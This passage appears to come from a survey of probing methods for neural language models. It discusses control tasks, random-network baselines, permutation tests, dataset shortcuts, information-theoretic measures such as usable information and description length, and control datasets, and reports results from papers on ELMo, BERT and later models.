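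Control tasks suit properties of words because the same words recur. The subject-number task is harder to control because each sentence normally appears only once, so a probe could not use its random label to predict the label of the next sentence. A researcher could instead randomly assign "singular" or "plural" to each final word, so that, for example, every opening ending in "cabinet" was labelled plural. This control would detect a probe that had memorised final words, but not one that had learned to count plural nouns.

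### Networks that learned nothing

A researcher can also randomise the network instead of the labels. In experiments by Conneau and colleagues, an untrained encoder came within about five points of trained ones on subject number. However, it received word vectors from an already trained model, which contain information about number, and its random weights only mixed them.

Conneau and colleagues also used a simpler baseline with no neural network, a naive Bayes classifier that saw only the words in each sentence and added up the evidence from each one. It was 77.7 per cent accurate on the tense of the main verb, 68.9 per cent on the number of the subject and 64.0 per cent on the number of the object, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The main verbs in the test sentences never appeared as main verbs in training, so the classifier must have used other words. In 95.2 per cent of the tense task's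 test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the sentence's verbs.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, removed the help from trained word vectors. They compared LSTMs trained on several tasks with one whose weights and word vectors were all random. They also varied how much labelled data the probe received, and included a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. Their part-of-speech accuracies, in per cent, were:

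| Share of the probe's training data | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Language model trained on 63 million sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the data, the untrained network was only three points behind the language model. With 1 per cent of the data, it was twenty points behind and did worse than the simple word baseline. The pattern was the same on a harder task, with 1,327 tags that describe how each word combines with its neighbours, where the gap grew from about eight points to about twenty-two.

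A probe on an untrained LSTM does well with plenty of training data because the LSTM still updates its vector at every word, using fixed random weights. Its vector after "the keys" differs from its vector after "keys the", so the vector holds some information about recent words and their order. With enough examples, a probe can memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training classifiers to name a nearby word from a single vector, for example to recover "I" from the vector for "NLP" in "I love NLP". The classifiers were more accurate on vectors from the untrained networks than on vectors from any of the trained ones.

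The trained networks preserve less information about neighbouring words than the random networks do, but they yield better tags, so word identity alone can't explain their advantage.

Hewitt and Liang combined the random-label and random-network controls. They ran an untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on its output reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, almost as high as the 96.6 per cent for ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained LSTM and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, but 20.6 is still high for layers that had learned nothing. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That may be right even here, because the trained word vectors carry information about part of speech, but high selectivity doesn't show that the layer under study produced the information.

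### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates a similar error with BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers have probed extensively. The paper randomises all of BERT's weights, runs 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averages the vectors for each sentence. A simple probe can then classify the sentences as positive or negative more accurately than chance. The random network has learned nothing about films, but its output still depends on which words it receives, and words such as "awful" occur more often in negative reviews.

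The paper's remedy is a hypothesis test. The researcher makes B copies of the network, each with new random weights, and trains the same probe on each. If T_obs is the probe's accuracy on the trained network, then

p = (1 + number of random networks with accuracy ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. A small p-value means that random networks rarely match the trained one.

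The paper applied this test to 1,000 review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the later layers showed a rising advantage that a larger experiment might confirm. For part of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The paper notes that the other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already available in the word vectors.

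Another experiment separated the contributions of word vectors and later layers to predicting a place's latitude and longitude from its name. It used a small model called Pythia, keeping the trained word vectors but randomising the layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, while the output of the last random layer explained about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they added to the geographic information in the word vectors.

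Random networks expose only some of the ways an interpretation can go wrong. The paper distinguishes four:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for their number.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a linear probe looks for a property that the network encodes nonlinearly.
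- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** A researcher measures whether a property is decodable, for example, and reports that the network computes it.

The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest problem and traces it to two causes. One is underspecification, which mainly affects probes and other predictive methods. Many predictors can fit the same data, and the data don't determine which of them would generalize. Restricting the permitted explanations helps, for instance by limiting the size of the probe.

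The other cause is overdetermination, which mainly affects experiments that intervene on a network. Suppose units A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone produces the right output, and one who switches off A finds the same for B, so they could report different mechanisms. Setting each unit to 1 in turn when X is 0 shows that both affect the output. More varied interventions are therefore the main remedy, though in a large network nobody knows in advance which ones will separate the pathways.

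### Shortcuts in the data

Some high scores for random networks come from overlap between the test and training data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe classifies a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases from its representation. They measured the share of test items that also appeared in the training data with a single label, which a probe could label from memory. The share was between 90 and 98 per cent in three part-of-speech datasets, but only 3 per cent in a dataset about relations between nouns.

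Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed these items from the test sets and compared BERT with a randomly initialised copy. On OntoNotes, one of the part-of-speech datasets, a linear probe was 82 per cent accurate with the trained BERT and 17 per cent with the random one. Most of the datasets showed similar differences. They conclude that biased test data largely explain why random encoders had seemed so good, and that more elaborate probes may not be needed to distinguish trained encoders from random ones.

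Their filter left some cases unresolved. When a linear probe had to decide whether two words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed sentences, were grammatically connected, it scored 64.5 per cent on BERT and 63.1 per cent on the random copy. An MLP probe scored 86.7 and 80.1 per cent. The random copy's word vectors were also random, so a large gap can reflect information in BERT's word vectors as well as what its later layers do with context.

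Removing repeated items still leaves some correlations between words and grammar, because many words belong almost exclusively to one grammatical category. A probe may therefore identify the word and get the category as a by-product. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reversing the direction of prediction. Its encoding probe predicts the representation from properties of the text.

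The method fits a linear regression to all the chosen properties and measures the unexplained variance, the share of variation in the representation that the regression fails to reproduce. It then drops one set of properties, refits the regression, and records how much the unexplained variance rises. Suppose the full regression leaves 40 per cent unexplained. If the figure stays at 40 after grammatical category is dropped, category adds nothing to what the word's identity already explains. If it rises to 45, category explains some variation that the word's identity does not.

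For BERT, dropping either the lexical or the syntactic properties increased the unexplained variance, and the lexical ones mattered more. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes syntactic information beyond what words alone can explain. But their syntactic properties include word position and sentence length as well as grammatical labels. BERT receives position as input, so some of the syntactic properties' contribution may have little to do with grammar.

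The reversal also shows that a decoding score is a poor measure of a property's share of the representation. In a speech model trained further to identify speakers, a conventional probe could still recover speech sounds from the top layers with above-baseline accuracy, but dropping the phonetic properties barely affected the reconstruction of those layers. Shen and colleagues warn that such rankings depend on how many dimensions each set of properties has, and that their method is observational and cannot establish causes.

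### Controls for current models

Researchers still use Hewitt and Liang's control task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech data by giving each distinct word a random tag. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied control tasks to 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. For inflection, such as whether a word is plural or past tense, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1. Linear probes were generally more selective than MLPs, as they had been on ELMo.

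Selectivity was close to zero for predicting a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". Li and Subramani attribute the high accuracy in early layers mostly to surface correlations. But a low score is hard to avoid here because almost every word form has only one base form. The real task, like the control task, therefore consists largely of learning a fixed label for each word, so subtracting one accuracy from the other leaves little difference.

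Other studies have changed the unit that receives the random label. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. They took the hidden state at one token of a model's written reasoning and inserted it into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. A linear probe predicted this label from the state alone. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

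States from early in the reasoning are labelled "recovering" more often than later ones, so a probe might succeed just by detecting a state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this. One gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by detecting position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. If 40 per cent of the states at the tenth token are labelled "recovering", 40 per cent still are after the shuffle, but which states have the label is now random. A probe that relied only on position would do equally well on real and shuffled labels.

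On Llama, the probes scored 0.62 on the random position labels and 0.55 on the shuffled ones, far below 0.84. Selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task, but only 0.04 for Qwen on questions about causation. Position therefore does not explain the results. Question difficulty might explain some of them, because shuffling also breaks the link between a label and its question. A probe that had learned only to distinguish easy questions from hard ones would pass this control.

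In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions in training by testing whether a probe could separate them from new questions. The two sets may also differ in topic or style, so Braun subtracted a baseline estimated from pairs of sets with a similar surface difference. One result appeared significant (p = 0.0075), but p rose to 0.0745 when Braun allowed for the baseline's uncertainty. The corrected method detected no contamination even in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions, so its negative results can't show that a model is uncontaminated.

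### What a passed control licenses

Passing a control supports a more specific claim than raw accuracy alone. If a linear probe does well on real labels and badly on random ones, its score is unlikely to come from memorising words. If it does better on the trained network than on copies with random weights, training made the property easier to decode. If it still succeeds after a known shortcut is removed, that shortcut was not necessary. Each claim holds only for the family of probes, layer and sentences tested, and shortcuts that nobody controlled for may remain.

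None of these claims is about whether the trained model uses the property, because the controls don't test how its later layers respond to it. They change the probe's labels, substitute a different network or filter the probe's data. A probe could pass all of them on the model imagined earlier, which stores the subject's number but makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. The probe could not learn thousands of random word labels from the activation that stores the subject's number. It would also score higher than a probe on an untrained network and keep its score on sentences chosen to rule out shortcuts.

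A probe's failure on a control doesn't show that the model doesn't use the property. A large MLP probe may have low selectivity because it can memorise words, even if the model's later layers use the information the probe was meant to find.

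## What information theory says a probe measures

Control experiments subtract a probe's own ability to learn from its score. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to control tasks and also rejects the preference for simple probes. Its argument starts from a definition of what a probe estimates.

### Entropy, mutual information and a probe's loss

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a property Z takes each value z with probability p(z), its entropy is

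H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

When singular and plural subjects are equally common, the subject's number has an entropy of 1 bit. When nine in ten subjects are singular, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "singular" is usually right. The conditional entropy H(Z | R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation R. Mutual information is the difference:

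I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

Nobody can calculate H(Z | R) directly for a language model, because it depends on the true probability of each value given each vector. A probe provides an estimate. It assigns a probability to each value, and its loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one, so 0.5 costs 1 bit and 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. On average, the loss on new examples equals H(Z | R) plus a penalty, the KL divergence, for the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so

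I(Z; R) ≥ H(Z) − loss

Harding's information criterion relies on the same bound. If grammatical number has an entropy of 1 bit, a linear probe with a loss of 0.40 bits means the representation carries at least 0.60 bits of information about it, and an MLP with a loss of 0.15 bits raises that minimum to 0.85. Both bounds hold, but the second is closer to the true value. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* therefore recommends using the best-performing probe available, however complex.

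Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. The paper calls this a false dichotomy because the two are the same under its definition. It also says there is no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of how people learn words. Hewitt and Liang worried about the MLP's mistakes on words such as "Systems", but the paper argues that more complex probes make fewer mistakes overall and so are less likely to mislead researchers about what a representation contains.

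Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the dichotomy by rearranging the same equation:

loss = H(Z) − I(Z; R) + KL divergence

A probe's loss can be low because the representation carries a lot of information or because the probe fits the true probabilities closely. If a probe has a lower loss on the third layer than on the sixth, the third layer may contain more information, or the probe may just fit the true probabilities more closely there.

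### Why "is it encoded?" has almost no content

Alain and Bengio had already pointed out that no step of computation can add information about the input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* shows that, under a mild assumption, BERT doesn't lose any either. If S is the sentence, the proof runs as follows:

1. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so I(Z; S) ≥ I(Z; BERT(S)).
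2. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, there is a function that recovers the sentence from its vectors.
3. Recovering the sentence is also a step of computation, so I(Z; BERT(S)) ≥ I(Z; S).
4. The two quantities are therefore equal.

The assumption is in the second step. The paper defends it by noting that there are far more possible vectors than sentences, so two sentences would almost never share a vector even if vectors were assigned at random. This argument ignores the fact that real computers round numbers. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers, the type of network used in BERT and most current language models, are not strictly invertible, because several of their operations can produce the same output from different inputs. It considers language models invertible only in a narrower sense that restricts the inputs.

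The result applies to much more than BERT. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine a table that assigns a different whole number to every sentence. Those numbers have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representations. If a property can be worked out from a sentence, then by this definition every layer of nearly every network encodes it, even if the network is untrained. A perfect probe would measure how much English sentences reveal about their grammar, without measuring anything specific to BERT. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* concludes that looking for syntax in BERT's vectors is nonsensical under the paper's own definition, because the answer is known in advance.

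### Control functions

The paper proposes a comparison to put a probe's result in context. A control function c turns a representation into something less informative. In the experiments, it identifies the word that a BERT vector belongs to and returns that word's fastText embedding, a fixed vector that ignores context. The gain is the information lost in this step:

G = I(Z; R) − I(Z; c(R)) = H(Z | c(R)) − H(Z | R)

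The paper estimated the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in 11 languages, training 50 MLPs for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. Knowing the fastText embedding reduced this to 0.39 bits, and knowing the BERT vector reduced it to 0.23, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the entropy. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the 11 languages. For dependency labels, which show, for example, whether a noun is the subject or object of its verb, BERT did better in all 11, but the largest gain, in English, was only 12 per cent.

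In Basque and Finnish, the estimated gain for parts of speech was −0.06 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, because the control function only removes information. With limited training data, the probes must have failed to extract some of the information in BERT's vectors. Mutual information does not measure how hard information is to extract, and the paper ends with a call for researchers to define "ease of extraction" rigorously.

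Control functions are also closer to control tasks than they seemed. Zhu and Rudzicz showed that, if researchers measure selectivity by loss instead of accuracy, the two methods have the same error apart from terms that don't matter for choosing a probe. Their proof assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation, which is not true of Hewitt and Liang's word-based labels.

Zhu and Rudzicz also ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by selectivity and by gain. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They call this strong agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlated about as well, at 0.06 to 0.18. But all these correlations are weak. Choosing between accuracy and loss seems to affect the ranking about as much as choosing between the two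 controls.

### Usable information

The earlier example of two activations that determine a property only in combination also shows what mutual information leaves out. Let the activations a and b be independent random bits, and let the property be z = a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The entropy of z is 1 bit, and knowing both a and b removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between z and the pair (a, b) is 1 bit, the maximum.

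A linear probe trained to minimise its loss learns nothing here. Any weight on a that helps when b is 0 does equal harm when b is 1, so the best weights are zero and the probe gives z a 50 per cent chance of being 1 every time. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without the representation. (Getting three of the four combinations right, as a linear probe can, would mean being confidently wrong about the fourth.) An MLP with two hidden units, u = max(0, a + b) and v = max(0, a + b − 1), gets every case right:

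| a | b | u | v | u − 2v | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that the next layer keeps b but replaces a with c = a XOR b. This loses no information, because a equals c XOR b. The mutual information with z is still 1 bit, but a linear probe can now read c directly.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that captures this change. They first choose a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Then

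H_V(Z | R) = the lowest average loss that predictors in V can approach when given R

I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z | ∅) − H_V(Z | R)

where ∅ means that the predictor receives no representation. In the example, the usable information for linear classifiers is 0 bits at the first layer and 1 bit at the second. For small MLPs it is 1 bit at both. If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information.

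Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encryption. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt an intercepted message, so the encrypted text has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. The encrypted text has almost no usable information for a reader without the key, and decrypting it creates usable information. Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. For families of limited complexity, Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the likely error of an estimate from a finite sample.

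Hewitt and colleagues accept the data-processing argument but conclude that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a representation encodes a property. A linear probe's success is then evidence that the property is encoded linearly, and its failure is evidence only against linear encoding.

### Conditional probing

Measures of usable information can still be misleading when a researcher subtracts a baseline's score from a layer's. For example, a representation might contain only the grammatical information that words leave open, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe would do worse on this representation than on ordinary word embeddings. Subtracting the embeddings' score would give a negative result, even though the representation contains exactly what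 context contributes.

Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline B to both probes. One receives B alone, padded with zeros, and the other receives B and the representation side by side. The difference in their losses estimates

I_V(R → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, R)

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit Hewitt and Liang's question about ELMo's layers, with linear probes and the word embeddings as the baseline. When they simply subtracted the baseline, the result for parts of speech was 0.20 bits in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing, the results were 0.22 and 0.20, so the gap was half as large. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in the later layers. With conditional probing, they found that only the part already available in the word embeddings faded. For sentiment and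 the names of people and places, the method didn't change the pattern across layers.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) extends the method by letting the baseline be any set of information that suits the research question and by adding a ceiling, which shows how well the full input could predict the property. A score of 0.6 is close to the maximum if the ceiling is 0.65, but not if the ceiling is 1.

### Description length

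Usable information depends on the best probe in a family, no matter how hard that probe is to find. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also account for that difficulty. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a set of representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because a label to which it assigns probability p takes only −log₂ p bits to send. Bob needs the probe too, so the total also includes the bits needed to send it.

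The online code avoids sending the probe. Alice and Bob agree in advance on its architecture, starting weights and training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels without using a probe. Both then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses hers to encode the next block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has every label.

Take eight labels, each singular or plural, in blocks of two, two and four. Suppose that the real labels follow a pattern that a probe learns quickly, while random labels are harder to learn. If the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability, the costs might be:

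| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 3–4 | 2 labels | 0.64 bits (p = 0.8) | 2.00 bits (p = 0.5) |
| 5–8 | 4 labels | 0.30 bits (p = 0.95) | 2.06 bits (p = 0.7) |
| Total | | 2.94 bits | 6.06 bits |

Without a probe, encoding either set of labels would take 8 bits. Even if both probes eventually became equally accurate, the random labels would still have the longer code because their probe took longer to learn them.

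Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send, so training tends to remove units the probe doesn't need.

They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task on ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. These are the results for the online code, in thousands of bits:

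| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels | Code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate with random labels than with real ones, but the random labels needed a much longer code because they required a larger probe. With the variational code, training shrank the probe's two hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real labels, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on the word embeddings. Accuracy was no higher for the real labels in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

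Description length also distinguished ELMo from a copy whose weights above the word embeddings were random. On another part-of-speech dataset, probes were 97.8 per cent accurate on the trained first layer and 95.7 per cent on the random one, but the online code was 192,000 bits long for the trained layer and 294,000 for the random one. The word embeddings alone needed 462,000 bits, so even the random layer shortened the code considerably.

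The two codes gave similar results, which surprised Voita and Titov because the variational code had been far less efficient in earlier experiments on images. Sun also notes that online codes usually give tighter estimates. Belinkov cites Lovering and others, who found that description length correlates with a model's predictions, but calculating description length does not involve those predictions.

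Pimentel and Cotterell, who co-wrote the original mutual-information argument, later made the amount of training data part of their definition of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) models a probe as a learner that starts with prior beliefs and updates them with each labelled example. Information is the reduction in the learner's loss when it also sees the representation. This approaches usable information for the learner's family of predictors as the data becomes unlimited, but it can be negative when there is very little data. This happened with BERT, whose long vectors led the learner to overfit and do worse than one that ignored the representation and learned only how common each label was.

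### Accuracy against simplicity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity alone can settle which probe to use. Choosing only for accuracy leads back to the conclusion that all representations contain the same information, while choosing only for simplicity favours one-hot vectors, which represent each word in the vocabulary with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. A very simple probe can do little more than recognise words, and one-hot vectors make that trivial.

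They therefore trained many probes on each representation and plotted accuracy against complexity. For linear probes, one measure of complexity was the nuclear norm, which reflects the size of the weight matrix. For MLPs, the measure was how well the probe could memorise shuffled labels. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises probe accuracy on a representation across all levels of complexity.

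FastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at predicting parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task being too easy, since looking words up in the training data gives 86 per cent accuracy in English. They then trained probes to recover the whole grammatical tree of a sentence. Here BERT had a hypervolume of 0.57 in English, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. It also led in three of the other four languages, but fastText was slightly ahead in Marathi.

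The method still requires researchers to choose a measure of complexity, and different measures can favour different representations. Description length has a similar weakness. *Pareto Probing* points out that the variational code depends on a prior (assumptions about which weights are likely), and that a researcher could choose one to favour particular probes. The online code also depends on the architecture and training procedure that Alice and Bob agree on.

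### Do later layers read linearly?

A common defence of linear probes is that if a linear classifier can read a property from a layer, later layers can easily read it too. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) draws this inference, though only "in principle".

The design of transformers offers some support. A layer's attention heads and feed-forward block both begin by multiplying their input by weight matrices, so a property that lies along a single direction is available to them in their first step. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that such constraints explain why linear readouts succeed in networks that are nonlinear overall. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes on models trained to track whether a count is odd or even, or to match brackets. At the layers where the answer became readable, the MLP was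 at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate. The gap was larger in some earlier layers, about 6 points in one case, which suggests that the models first encoded the answer partly nonlinearly and later made it linear.

A linear probe's failure to find a property doesn't show that later layers can't use it. A feed-forward block is itself a small MLP, so it could compute a XOR b from a and b, which a linear probe can't do. When a linear probe does find a property, a later layer could read it too, but that layer's weights may cancel out the direction that encodes it.

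Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, therefore propose that a probe should have the same form as the component that would use the representation. A linear probe matches a model's final layer, which typically applies a linear map and converts the results into probabilities. An attention head instead multiplies the vectors of two words by separate matrices and compares the results to determine how much one word attends to the other. Their attentional probe does the same with newly trained matrices.

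Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its grammatical tree. The attentional probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, while a more restricted probe that used the same matrix for both words extracted at most 23 bits from any model tested. The restricted probe, modelled on earlier work, therefore underestimated what an attention head could obtain. But when they examined BERT's own attention heads with their original weights, none produced a pattern that closely resembled the trees. The heads might each use part of the information, or they might not use it at all.

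Recent papers often justify linear probes with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that the theoretical results usually cited for the hypothesis apply only to the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. They also list counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

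A probe's result can depend on how researchers label the property. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes classified pieces with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", but with 99 per cent accuracy when the labels were "mine" and "yours". Lee and colleagues argue that researchers who claim to have found a linear representation should always specify the model, layer, feature and dataset, and whether they mean that the feature is present or that the model uses it.

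*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes whether a layer stores features linearly from whether the next layer can read them linearly. It proves that nonlinear decoding can achieve more than linear decoding even when storage is linear. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that, for one family of prompts about sequences, an MLP probe could identify the correct next token in most cases from layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, but the information was not linearly accessible until layer 19. The linear test was strict because it used the model's own output layer rather than a newly trained probe. Adding a trained linear map for each layer narrowed the gap by only two to five layers.

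Usable information, description length and the Pareto frontier make "encoded" a more useful notion because they can distinguish representations that mutual information cannot. But they depend only on the representations, the labels and the researcher's choice of probes and training methods. The architectural bottleneck principle also takes into account the form of the model's next component, but not its weights. If someone kept BERT's first six layers and replaced everything above them with a program that ignores its input and always outputs "the", every one of these measures would give the same result at the sixth layer as before.

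## Models trained so that the property is not needed

Researchers can train a model on a task that a particular property does not help solve. If a probe still finds the property in the model's representations, the task's requirements cannot explain why it is there. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built such tasks in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by filtering an existing dataset and by inventing a small artificial language.

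### Inference in a single tense

The main task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or does neither. MultiNLI, a standard dataset for the task, has about 393,000 training pairs. Tense can affect the answer, since "The shop closed" does not establish that "The shop closes".

Ravichander and colleagues built what they call a control dataset by keeping only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left about 70,000. Because the tense never varies, it can't help a model choose between answers. They built two more control datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. Unlike a control task, which changes the probe's labels, a control dataset changes the data the model learns from.

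They trained the same sentence encoders on each control dataset and, for comparison, on equally large random samples of MultiNLI. They then probed both groups using Conneau and colleagues' sentences. These are the probe's accuracies, in per cent, for an encoder that averages the vectors of a bidirectional LSTM. Random guessing gives 50.

| Starting word vectors | Property | Control dataset | Ordinary data, same size |
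|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Tense | 82.79 | 82.93 |
| Pretrained | Subject number | 78.81 | 79.53 |
| Pretrained | Object number | 75.48 | 76.11 |
| Random | Tense | 63.07 | 63.75 |
| Random | Subject number | 69.12 | 68.50 |
| Random | Object number | 63.77 | 63.89 |

The probe scored 0.14 points lower when tense was useless for the task. The encoder trained on the control dataset was no worse at inference. It was 65.1 per cent accurate on past-tense test pairs, compared with 63.5 per cent for the other encoder.

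Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on another task. The probe reached 82.2 per cent accuracy on tense when the encoder only added up these vectors. When the word vectors started out random, accuracy on tense fell to about 63 per cent, but it was still nearly the same for the two kinds of training data.

The filter relied on an automatic parser, and its tense labels agreed with those of Conneau and colleagues only 89 per cent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. A more serious limitation is that nobody established whether the encoders trained on ordinary data used tense. If neither group of encoders used it, we would expect similar probe scores. The experiment shows that a probe can find a property the task didn't require, but it doesn't compare that property with one the model is known to use.

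### The letter c

The artificial language gave Ravichander and colleagues firmer control. Premises and hypotheses were strings of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long, and a premise entailed a hypothesis if both began with the same letter. Thus "a" entails "ab" but not "ba". They then inserted the letter c somewhere after the first letter of some strings, and probed an LSTM's final vector for whether the string contained a c. They distributed c in four ways:

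- **Noise.** Half of the strings, chosen at random, contained c. The probe was 90.3 per cent accurate.
- **Uncorrelated.** Every premise beginning with a contained c, which reveals something about the premise but not the answer. The probe was 93.6 per cent accurate.
- **Partial.** Every premise and hypothesis beginning with a contained c, so the model could look for c instead of a. The probe was 91.1 per cent accurate.
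- **Full.** Both strings contained c whenever the answer was "entailed", so c alone gave the answer away. The probe was 100 per cent accurate.

The strongest evidence comes from the noise condition, where the model got every test pair right although c appeared at random. Its answers therefore did not depend on c, but the probe still detected c nine times out of ten. Ravichander and colleagues call this incidental encoding.

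Training does not penalise an LSTM for leaving a trace of c in its vector if there is room. The effect of model size fits this explanation. Across vector lengths from 10 to 600 numbers, accuracy on the main task hardly changed, but the probe did worse on the smaller models. The size of the probe mattered less, since larger probes were not reliably better and every size tested scored well above chance.

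They also tried to make the model discard c by training it so that a second classifier could not detect the letter. In the noise condition, this classifier's accuracy fell to about chance, at 47.8 per cent, but a new classifier trained afterwards detected c with 95.3 per cent accuracy.

### How much one counterexample refutes

Like Su and Zhang's proof, this result refutes the rule that a model uses whatever a probe can decode, but it does not show how often the rule fails. If models used 80 of every 100 properties that probes could decode, the rule would be false, but a successful probe would still be fair evidence that a model used the property. Ravichander and colleagues picked their properties because the tasks did not need them, so their results can't be used to estimate that proportion.

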